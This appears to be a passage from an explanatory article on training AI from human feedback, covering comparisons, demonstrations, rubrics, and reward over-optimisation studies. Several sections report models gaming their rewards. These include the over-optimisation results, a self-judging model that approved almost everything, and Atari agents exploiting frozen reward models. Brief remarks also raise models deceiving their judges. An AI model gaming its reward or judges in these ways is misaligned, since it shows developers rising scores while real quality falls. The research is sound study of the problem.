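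Comparisons also don't have a large price advantage over demonstrations. In the figures Raghavendra and colleagues collected, a demonstration costs about one to two times as much as a comparison. Since a demonstration can carry many more bits, it may be better value even at twice the price. But these estimates are for fairly short texts, and demonstrations of specialist work can cost far more.

*GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on tasks from real jobs, gives a rough measure of how long feedback takes on specialist work. It recorded how long experts said the tasks took them and estimated how long other experts needed to review a model's attempt. For a subset of these tasks, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives averages of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to review it. If comparing two attempts takes twice as long as reviewing one, a comparison takes 54% as long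 as a demonstration and yields at most one bit of information.

*Counting the Bandages* also points out that if an expert reviews every attempt, even a model that works instantly can't make the process more than about 3.7 times faster (404/109). Training would face the same kind of limit if a person had to judge every attempt. A reward model removes the limit by scoring most attempts, but then its accuracy matters more.

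Comparisons also go out of date. They are most useful when the answers come from a recent version of the model being trained, because each model makes different mistakes, and a model stops making the mistakes people have already judged as it improves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that demonstrations for a base model don't have this restriction, so developers can collect them with less time pressure. A company that buys comparisons before its training software is ready may never use them, and the book suggests that developers have probably wasted millions of dollars this way.

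### Choosing better questions

*Active querying* means choosing the questions whose answers should improve the reward model most. The simplest version is to ask people about pairs where the model gives each option a probability close to 0.5 of being preferred. Asking helps if the prediction is close to 0.5 because the model hasn't learned what people prefer, but not if it's because people have no preference.

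In the 2017 method, people compare pairs on which three reward models disagree. This helps to separate these cases, because the system looks for a better pair if all three models predict 0.5. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) call this disagreement a crude approximation of how much information a question would provide.

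Cercola and colleagues estimate a reward model's uncertainty from its last layer, which takes less computation than training several models. Their system pairs the answer that currently looks best with either another strong answer, to refine the top choice, or one whose chance of beating it is especially uncertain. On a two-dimensional test problem, an equal mix of these two aims needed the fewest questions. Their language-model test used a network with only 70 million parameters, too small to show whether the method helps with a modern chatbot.

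If a model almost never writes a good answer, choosing among its answers can't help. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore add a bonus during training for kinds of answers that past comparisons have rarely covered. In the simplest case, the bonus is divided by the square root of the number of relevant comparisons, so after 100 comparisons it is a tenth of what it was after one. This keeps the model from abandoning a promising kind of answer because of a few unlucky judgements. The method outperformed earlier ones in their tests.

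Active querying doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested it with online DPO, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons as the language model trains. Active querying brought little or no improvement over picking questions at random. The experiments covered one selection method, two datasets and models with up to 7 billion parameters. One possible reason is that pretrained models already capture much of what people want, which leaves less for well-chosen questions to add.

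### A tenth of the labels

In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that their method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match what ordinary RLHF achieved with 200,000. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of the company's Gemma model. Earlier active methods had cut the number of labels by a factor of only two to five.

Training repeats these steps:

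1. The language model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. A hundred small networks, attached to a shared reward model, predict which answer in each possible pair would win. For each prompt, the system selects the pair on which their predictions vary most.
3. A judge chooses the better answer in each selected pair, and the system updates the reward model.
4. The language model trains on the new reward model's predictions.

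One prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The system would gain almost nothing from comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", because the answers mean the same thing. It chose to ask about "positive" and "Neutral" instead. Suppose all hundred networks predict a 0.5 chance of winning for the first answer in the first pair. For the second pair, half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

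Updating both models continuously had caused trouble in earlier work, where performance rose for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented this with what they call an *affirmative nudge*. If the reward model gives an answer a probability p of beating its rival, training changes that answer's likelihood in proportion to

p − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive number. Without ε, a 70% favourite gets a push of +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. If ε is 0.01, the pushes are +0.21 and −0.19, so training encourages the better answer slightly more than it discourages the worse one.

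The labels in this experiment came from a simulator instead of people. The simulator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The researchers also used it to measure how often the finished model beat the original. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn one model's preferences efficiently. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are likely to carry over to people because such a large simulator makes sufficiently complex choices. But those choices exactly follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model trained on them also assumes. Real judges get tired, disagree with one another and make mistakes that don't fit the formula.

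The comparison also gives the new method an advantage, because ordinary RLHF in this experiment collected every label on answers from the starting model, whereas developers often collect fresh labels in several rounds during training. The team tested versions that did this, and those also needed fewer labels than the ordinary method. So part of the tenfold gain comes from labelling the updated model's answers, and the rest from choosing the pairs well.

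Using real people would also slow training, which has to wait for the judges in every round. At 64 labels per round, 20,000 labels take more than 300 rounds, and data companies typically deliver labels in weekly batches. Still, at $1 to $10 per comparison, using 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 would save between $180,000 and $1.8 million.

The headline figure in the paper is larger still, a thousandfold gain, with one million labels matching a billion. This is an extrapolation. The team had 200,000 training prompts, and fitted the win rates to a curve of the form

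w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n / a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. They then extended the curve for ordinary RLHF to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of prompts they had. Small errors in the fit matter a great deal at that distance. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the old one. If the true ratio were 1.9, the gain at a million labels would be about 340.

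### Replacing the judge with a model and a set of principles

If a simulator can supply labels for an experiment, an AI judge can also supply them for real training. Anthropic introduced the best-known method, *Constitutional AI*, in 2022. People write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model applies them. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, the method has two parts:

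- The model answers a question, criticises its answer using a principle from the list, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the final answer becomes a demonstration for fine-tuning.
- A model reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the one that better follows a given principle. Its choices then train a reward model in the usual way.

The first part produces demonstrations and the second produces comparisons, so a constitution can replace human labour in both. Researchers call the second part *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF.

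*RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated in 2023 that an AI comparison cost less than a tenth as much as a human one, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge. At 2026 prices, 200,000 comparisons would cost at least $200,000 from people and less than $2,000 from a model. An AI judge can also answer within seconds, which suits methods that need labels after every round of training.

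*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes replacing human labels with AI labels as trading noise for bias. Human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but not the bias. This is a rule of thumb, and people have shared biases too, but when one AI judge provides every label, each of its biases affects the whole dataset.

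A constitution applies the same general principles to every question, while a *rubric* is a checklist, often written for a single question. For example, a user might ask for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric's firm rules are that the answer must list exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period, and its looser principles are that the writing should be clear and engaging. An AI judge checks the answer against each item, and training uses the result as a reward. Rubrics spread in late 2024 and 2025, as developers looked for something like a verifiable reward for questions without a single correct answer.

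Language models now often write the rubrics too. One set of instructions for science questions calls for 7 to 20 items, worth 1 to 5 points each, with 1 or 2 points off for common mistakes. Suppose an answer meets two essential items worth 5 points each, misses an optional one worth 2, and loses 1 point for a mistake. It scores 9 out of 12. A person or a model has decided that the missing detail matters less than half as much as an essential fact, and programmers often get this kind of weighting wrong in hand-written rewards.

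Rubrics can also be combined with comparisons. When Motwani and colleagues trained their story-writing model, an AI judge compared each story with the others for the same prompt, one criterion at a time. The story's reward was the share of these comparisons it won. Each new criterion received half the total weight, and the older ones split the other half equally. With five criteria, the newest counted for 1/2 and each of the others for 1/8, so the reward strongly favored improvement on the newest criterion while still counting the rest.

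Comparing every pair of eight stories on five criteria takes 140 judgements, so doing this for one prompt at each of 1,000 training steps would take 140,000. Using human judges would be impractical, as it would cost at least $140,000 at 2026 prices. The same approach improved the model's score on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, by 14.6%, and did better than training with a separate rubric for each question.

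In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Explanations can guide a model in situations the writers didn't foresee, but they also leave more to the model's interpretation.

With constitutions and rubrics, people again write down what they want, as they did with hand-written reward functions, but now in ordinary language. A programmer who can't express "a well-scrambled egg" as arithmetic can ask for eggs that are soft but not runny, and a language model already has a good idea of what that means. The model learned this from human writing and, in most cases, from earlier human feedback, so the human contribution now comes at an earlier stage, where it is harder to see.

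### The judgements that people still make

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI models now write most demonstrations, because the best models usually produce better answers than people can write in large numbers. The evidence is mixed on whether AI can also replace people in comparing answers. Academic studies often find that AI labels work about as well as human ones, yet leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. They publish little about how they use it, so outsiders can't tell how much of an advantage it really is.

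Some studies recommend sending the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* divided the work similarly. People helped verify fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process used what the system had learned from those pairs to select tens of millions more. The human-checked pairs made up a couple of percent of the final data, but the team credits them with most of the improvement.

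People still choose which questions a model trains on, write the principles, supply correct answers for tests, and handle problems at the limit of what models can do. These jobs take fewer hours than labelling every pair, but a mistake in one of them can affect far more of the training than a single wrong label does. A badly worded principle, for example, can spoil every label that depends on it.

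People also have to check whether the training worked, since a model can raise an AI judge's scores without getting better at the task. Motwani and colleagues used no human labels to train their story-writing model, but they still asked people to judge the result.

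## Does the method hold up on large models and under heavy optimisation?

Christiano and colleagues tested learning from comparisons on simulated robots and Atari games, but many tasks people want done, such as summarising an article or answering a question, involve language. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI applied the method to language models in three projects, each time also training a model on demonstrations alone as a baseline.

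### A model that learned to copy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) started with GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter model that could only continue text. Labellers from Scale AI saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. 5,000 of these choices were enough to train the model to continue a story in a happy or vividly descriptive style. The labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

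Training the model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles took 60,000 labels. Labellers preferred its summaries to those of a baseline, the same GPT-2 fine-tuned on the human-written summaries that came with the posts and articles, for 97% of the Reddit posts and 80% of the news articles. They even preferred its summaries to the human-written ones, for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

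Those results were suspiciously good. The model had learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Using the first three sentences of the text as the summary, which requires no training, beat it on both. The researchers themselves thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

The instructions told labellers to penalise false statements but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is almost always true and is quick to check. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labellers in a hurry followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

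Copying did make the summaries more truthful. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The model trained on preferences got 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries right, while the baseline, which wrote in its own words, got 8 and 19 right.

The method worked in the sense that the model learned what its labellers rewarded. But the same group of labellers provided the training data and evaluated the result, so their approval couldn't show that they were rewarding the wrong thing.

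### A small model that beat a large one

The next project used larger models and much closer supervision of the judges. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. According to OpenAI, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. The researchers trained the contractors, answered their questions in a chat room and held video calls with them. The contractors agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

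The baseline models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The contractors compared each model's summaries with the users' own. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, and 43% of the time for a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on the users' summaries.

A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did better still, at about 70%. Part of its advantage was that the contractors liked longer summaries and the model learned to write them. Correcting for length reduced the figure to about 65%. The model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all its feedback had been about Reddit posts.

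This is strong evidence that feedback can be worth more than a tenfold increase in model size. It's weaker evidence against demonstrations, because the baseline was trained on Reddit users' summaries, which varied in quality. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and the team couldn't afford to spend as much on high-quality demonstrations for the baseline.

### From summaries to instructions

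InstructGPT extended the method to almost any request a user might make. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000, and then used RL to train the fine-tuned model to write answers that the reward model scored higher.

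Labellers preferred the full-sized InstructGPT 73.4% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the demonstrations alone. InstructGPT had learned from both demonstrations and rankings, so the result supports adding rankings to demonstrations rather than replacing demonstrations with rankings. Labellers also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but GPT-3 had trained on neither kind of data, so that result doesn't show how much the rankings contributed.

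The main judges were again the people who had supplied the training data. This time the team also hired labellers who had supplied none, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the main judges did. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in it. The preferences therefore weren't peculiar to a few individuals, although both groups were hired through the same companies.

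Training on preferences made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing in some of the original text-prediction training restored most of the lost performance.

### Can a model write better than its teachers?

When Meta began work on its Llama 2 chat models, many of the team preferred demonstrations, which carry more information per example, and distrusted RL as unstable. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that they changed their minds and stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540, partly because, in a check of 180 examples, the model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. They put more of their effort into comparisons and collected over 1.4 million.

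Their argument has two parts. First, annotators vary in how well they write, and a model trained on their answers learns to imitate the bad answers too. Annotators differ less when they compare answers, so a reward model quickly learns to give the bad ones low scores, and RL makes them rarer. Second, the model sometimes writes something even the best annotator wouldn't have thought of, but annotators can still recognise that it is better, just as people who can't paint can appreciate and criticise art.

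Suppose the annotators' answers range in quality from 2 to 9, with an average of 6. A model that copies them will also average about 6. Removing the bad answers could bring its average close to 9, but it still wouldn't surpass the best annotator. The model can only go beyond 9 if it occasionally writes a 10 and the judges recognise that answer as better.

The team had better evidence for the first part of this argument, since the worst answers gradually disappeared over successive versions of the model. The team also suggested that RLHF was the main reason language models had surpassed human annotators on certain tasks, but didn't check this by training a model on an equivalent amount of demonstrations. In OpenAI's 2020 project, the models wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones, but OpenAI pointed out that the human-written summaries were not the best that people could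 produce.

Comparisons also become less reliable when both answers are good in similar ways. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. When they called it "significantly better", the helpfulness reward model matched their choice 80.7% of the time. When they considered the difference negligible or were unsure, it matched only 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model will therefore have trouble improving further once its judges can barely tell its answers apart.

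### Preferences beside verifiable rewards

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals. RL with verifiable rewards is now also an important part of training these models.

AI companies' own documents suggest that they use learned judgements, from people or from other models, mostly for qualities that a program can't check. DeepSeek kept preference-based rewards for R1's general helpfulness, OpenAI combined users' ratings with other reward signals in its GPT-4o update, and Anthropic brings people's judgement into Claude's training partly through its constitution. The companies publish too little to show how much of this judging people still do for the leading models of 2026.

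Rubrics fall between the two kinds of reward, and *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) measured how close rubrics come to exact checks. The reward was based on the share of checklist items that an AI judge approved. If a user asked for three bullet points that mention Paris and don't use the word "travel", an answer judged to meet two of the three requirements would earn 2/3.

The researchers, most of them at the AI company Cohere, used this reward to train the company's small model Command R7B. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with exact rules instead of an AI judge raised the score to 88.9%, so the AI judge achieved about three-quarters of the gain from exact rules. This stage of training used no human comparisons.

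### When the score rises and quality falls

The main objection to preferences is that an agent can game a learned reward just as the boat in CoastRunners gamed a hand-written one. *Over-optimisation* means training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while true quality falls.

An early example appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where Pong agents trained on labels collected only at the start rallied endlessly. The labels came from a program with constant access to the true score, so better judges wouldn't have prevented this. The problem was that the labelled clips all came from the start of training, when the agent plays at random and probably loses many points and wins few. A reward model trained only on those clips has little information about what a winning shot looks like.

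Stiennon and colleagues trained several versions of their summariser against the same reward model, optimising some much more heavily than others, and asked labellers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until higher scores from the reward model went with summaries people liked less. In one strange example that OpenAI published, an over-trained model summarised a Reddit post asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in swearing.

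The team also tried a hand-written reward, the word-overlap score ROUGE. They generated many summaries of each post and selected the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model. As the number of summaries increased, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. Too much optimisation against either reward could make the summaries worse, but on this task the reward model was harder to exploit.

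### How far can training push?

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes more human judgements than most teams can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on the labels, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked how the gold score changed.

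They optimised in two ways, with RL and with *best-of-n*. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest.

To measure how far each method had moved from the starting model, they used the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before optimisation, π(y) is its probability afterwards, and the average is over the answers the optimised policy gives. If every answer it now gives is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The distance d is the square root of the divergence. For best-of-n, true reward followed the curve

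R = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the curve gives:

| Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

True reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. By d = 10 the answers are no better than the starting model's, and beyond that they are worse. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would think the answers were still improving.

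The constants in this table are chosen for easy arithmetic. In best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the distance is its square root, which grows very slowly with n. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 2.4, choosing from 60,000 gives about 3.2, and reaching 5 would take about 200 billion answers. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore have begun at a smaller distance than in the table. They found the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed that it held at 60,000.

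For RL, the curve was

R = d(a − b log d)

with different constants. RL moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so the same distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Larger reward models and more comparisons made over-optimisation less severe, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. When the language model being trained had 6 billion parameters, it reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This is more reassuring than what Pan and colleagues found with written rewards, where larger networks sometimes learned harmful shortcuts that smaller ones did not. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

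### Why the curve bends

Some of the shortfall comes from random error. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. The other point is noise, so choosing the highest-scoring answer selects for noise as well as quality.

This kind of error slows improvement but can't reverse it, because a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute actual declines mainly to answers unlike any the reward model has trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and at that point extra length makes them worse.

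The simulation measures the gap between the small reward model and its judge, but not the gap between the judge's choices and what people really want. If a model learns to deceive its judges, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward the deception.

Methods without a separate reward model also suffer from over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The curve used to describe over-optimisation in RL fitted these results well too. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

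### Fresh labels, penalties and several judges

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels as the model changes, so that the reward model learns about the answers it now has to score. Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain in true reward is

b × d × log k

If a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, a single round gives 4 × (1 − 0.5 × log 4), or about 1.2 points. Four rounds that each cover a distance of 1 give 1 point each, for a total of 4. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, which the team didn't test.

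Real experiments support the general idea, though less dramatically. The GPT-2 project compared summarisation models trained with fresh labels, collected during training, against models trained only with labels on the original model's outputs. People preferred the summaries from the models with fresh labels by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news articles. Fresh labels made no difference on the simpler style tasks.

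Collecting labels continuously was also difficult. OpenAI needed labels back within about half an hour, which left little time for quality control, and it often discovered bad labels only after training had finished. Its later summarising project collected labels in large batches instead. Meta collected them weekly for Llama 2 because its reward models quickly lost accuracy when they hadn't seen answers from the latest version of the model.

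Another remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. The reward becomes

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

If β is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is about 0.23. All three OpenAI projects used this penalty, which helps keep the text fluent and the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

But the penalty doesn't make the reward model more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, although they cautioned that this could depend on their settings.

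A model can also write fluently while being optimised for the wrong goal. During the GPT-2 project, a bug caused training to minimise a model's reward instead of maximising it, while still keeping its language natural. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. This happened overnight while the researchers slept, and they found out only when training had finished. OpenAI suggested giving labellers a way to stop training if they notice something wrong.

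The 2017 team used an ensemble of reward models to choose which clips to show, but developers can also use one to decide which answers to distrust. If three reward models give an answer 3, 3 and −1, the average is about 1.7, but a cautious system could use the lowest score, −1, in case the other two are too high. This fails if all three models make the same mistake, which is likely when they are trained on the same comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites several studies in which ensembles or similar cautious methods helped. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

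### How much optimisation the labels can support

Aouad and colleagues also asked how hard a developer can safely push with a given number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the improvement in true reward can be at most

σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is how much the quality of answers varies, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, more optimisation can help. Once K passes the other term, more optimisation can't raise the limit and may lead to over-optimisation, so only more labels help.

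Because of the logarithm, the limit rises slowly as labels are added. With σ and p both equal to 1, it is about 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by only 37%.

To test this, the team used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest true reward grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line explained only 57.1%. The pattern also held when added noise changed a third of the labels.

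A curve based on log M instead of its square root fitted almost as well, and occasionally better, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The experiment also used no human judges and selected among existing answers instead of training a new policy. The theory assumes that developers choose pairs without using the results of earlier comparisons, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from the active querying that Asghari and colleagues used.

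### When the model is its own judge

Using the model being trained as its own judge saves the compute needed to run a separate one, but it creates another way to game the reward. The model can get a higher reward by improving its answers or by judging them more leniently, and nothing in training favours better answers.

Dash and colleagues had a model grade its own answers against their checklists during training. The model began to approve almost everything, so its reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. The same kind of training with a fixed outside judge raised the score by about 11 points.

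They then combined several safeguards. They trained the model's judgement on examples with known answers and on its own recent work, had it judge each item several times, and penalised it for approving items in answers that had failed overall. The score rose to 77.0%, but those runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would still work after 400.

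## What do direct comparisons of the methods show?

Researchers can see what each kind of feedback contributes by training one agent on demonstrations alone, another on comparisons alone and a third on both, while keeping everything else the same. The language-model projects mostly didn't do this, partly because good demonstrations of writing are expensive. Several teams have come closer to this with games and robots.

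### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of agent on nine games. A skilled game tester demonstrated three to nine rounds of each game. An imitation agent only copied the tester. A preference agent learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, using the 2017 method with a different RL algorithm. A combined agent first copied the tester, then also learned from comparisons while its training kept pushing it towards the tester's actions. In most runs, a program with access to the real score made the comparisons.

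About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the combined agent to beat the imitation agent in at least seven of the nine games. The system also generated some extra labels for the combined agent by assuming that the tester's clips were better than the agent's early ones. The table gives average scores for six games that the 2017 team also used.

| Game | Tester | Preference agent | Preference agent with the 2017 algorithm | Combined agent |
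|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 20 | 85 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 13,000 | 14,000 |
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 500 |

In Pong, the tester who gave the demonstrations never won a game, so a perfect copy of that play wouldn't win either, but every agent that learned from comparisons won easily.

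The choice of RL algorithm sometimes mattered more than the demonstrations. In Qbert, adding demonstrations raised the score from 5,800 to 14,000, but the 2017 algorithm had reached 13,000 without any. In BeamRider, the 2017 algorithm scored higher without demonstrations than the combined agent did with them.

The other three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) are stronger evidence for demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, so the comparison is a tie. The preference agent made no progress in either game. In Hero, extra comparisons helped only if the agent also had demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, 20 minutes of the tester's play helped the combined agent reach about 3,000 points, though the tester averaged 33,000.

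Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score in the games. The team assumed that a person makes 750 comparisons an hour, so all 6,800 would take about nine hours.

Ibarz and colleagues also ran the combined agent with comparisons from contractors. These worked about as well as the program's comparisons in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became too passive to make progress. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain reward by dropping a ball and taking an easy hit after the restart.

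The combination still needed new comparisons during training. When the team froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it, the agent learned to exploit the model's errors in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and its real score collapsed. During normal training, people could label such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared.

### Teaching a robot arm

A game tester with a joystick can give excellent demonstrations, but few people can do the same with a robot arm. Palan and colleagues designed their method, DemPref, for this situation. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as how close the robot's hand gets to a target and how high it rises above the table. At first the program treats all sets of weights as equally likely. A demonstration then makes each set w more likely in proportion to

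exp( β w · Φ )

where Φ lists the demonstration's feature totals and β reflects how well the program expects the person to demonstrate. If β is 1, and the demonstration would earn 2 under one set of weights and 1 under another, the first set becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to the second. The program then shows the person new movements to compare, chosen so that any answer rules out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

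In simulations, Palan and colleagues measured how many questions the program needed to reach the same accuracy with and without a demonstration:

| Task | Questions after one demonstration | Questions without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 questions. With the robot arm, though, starting from three demonstrations worked less well than starting from one, because good demonstrations were harder to produce and poor ones made the program confident in the wrong weights.

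Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a target without hitting a box or lifting its hand too high. Each person used both inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions. They thought the robot did the task better when trained with DemPref, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both).

Palan and colleagues had chosen those numbers so that both systems learned about equally well from a simulated teacher. Real people struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, which probably explains much of the difference. In many cases the robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning didn't reach for the target at all. Sometimes its learned reward put so much weight on avoiding the box that, when the researchers moved the box closer, staying away from the target scored higher than reaching for it.

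Nobody in the study trained the arm with comparisons alone, so the result supports replacing four of the five demonstrations with questions, but not all five. Participants also didn't find DemPref any easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants spent more than 11 minutes waiting.

### Minecraft without a reward function

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 BASALT contest, in which teams could use any method they liked on four Minecraft tasks: finding a cave, building and photographing a waterfall, building an animal pen and building a village house. None of the tasks had a reward function. The organisers supplied more than 600 hours of demonstrations and a model that could already move around the game. They then retrained the finalists' agents with at most ten hours of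 human feedback.

Judges watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done the task better. The organisers turned these choices into scores and averaged them over the four tasks:

| Entry | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | Playing the game themselves | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Hand-written scripts and trained image detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from similar moments in the demonstrations | 0.13 |
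| voggite | Behavioural cloning with extra weight on rare actions | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Preferences and demonstrations | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Preferences and demonstrations | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

GoUp, the winning team, wrote much of its agent's policy by hand, so its method doesn't fit neatly into any of the three ways of giving a machine a goal. Detectors trained on thousands of labelled images recognised things such as caves, animals and flat ground. Scripts then controlled what the agent did next, including how it built each pillar, wall and door of the house. GoUp scored 1.11 on the house-building task, and no other team scored above 0.04. But scripts like these have to be rewritten for each new task.

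UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its own situation and copied what the player did next. It searched again when the situations no longer matched, or after about six seconds. Voggite gave rare but decisive actions more weight in training. The team also wrote rules that made the appropriate next step more likely, such as climbing down for the photograph after pouring the water. Voggite scored 0.43 on the waterfall task, compared with −0.23 for ordinary cloning.

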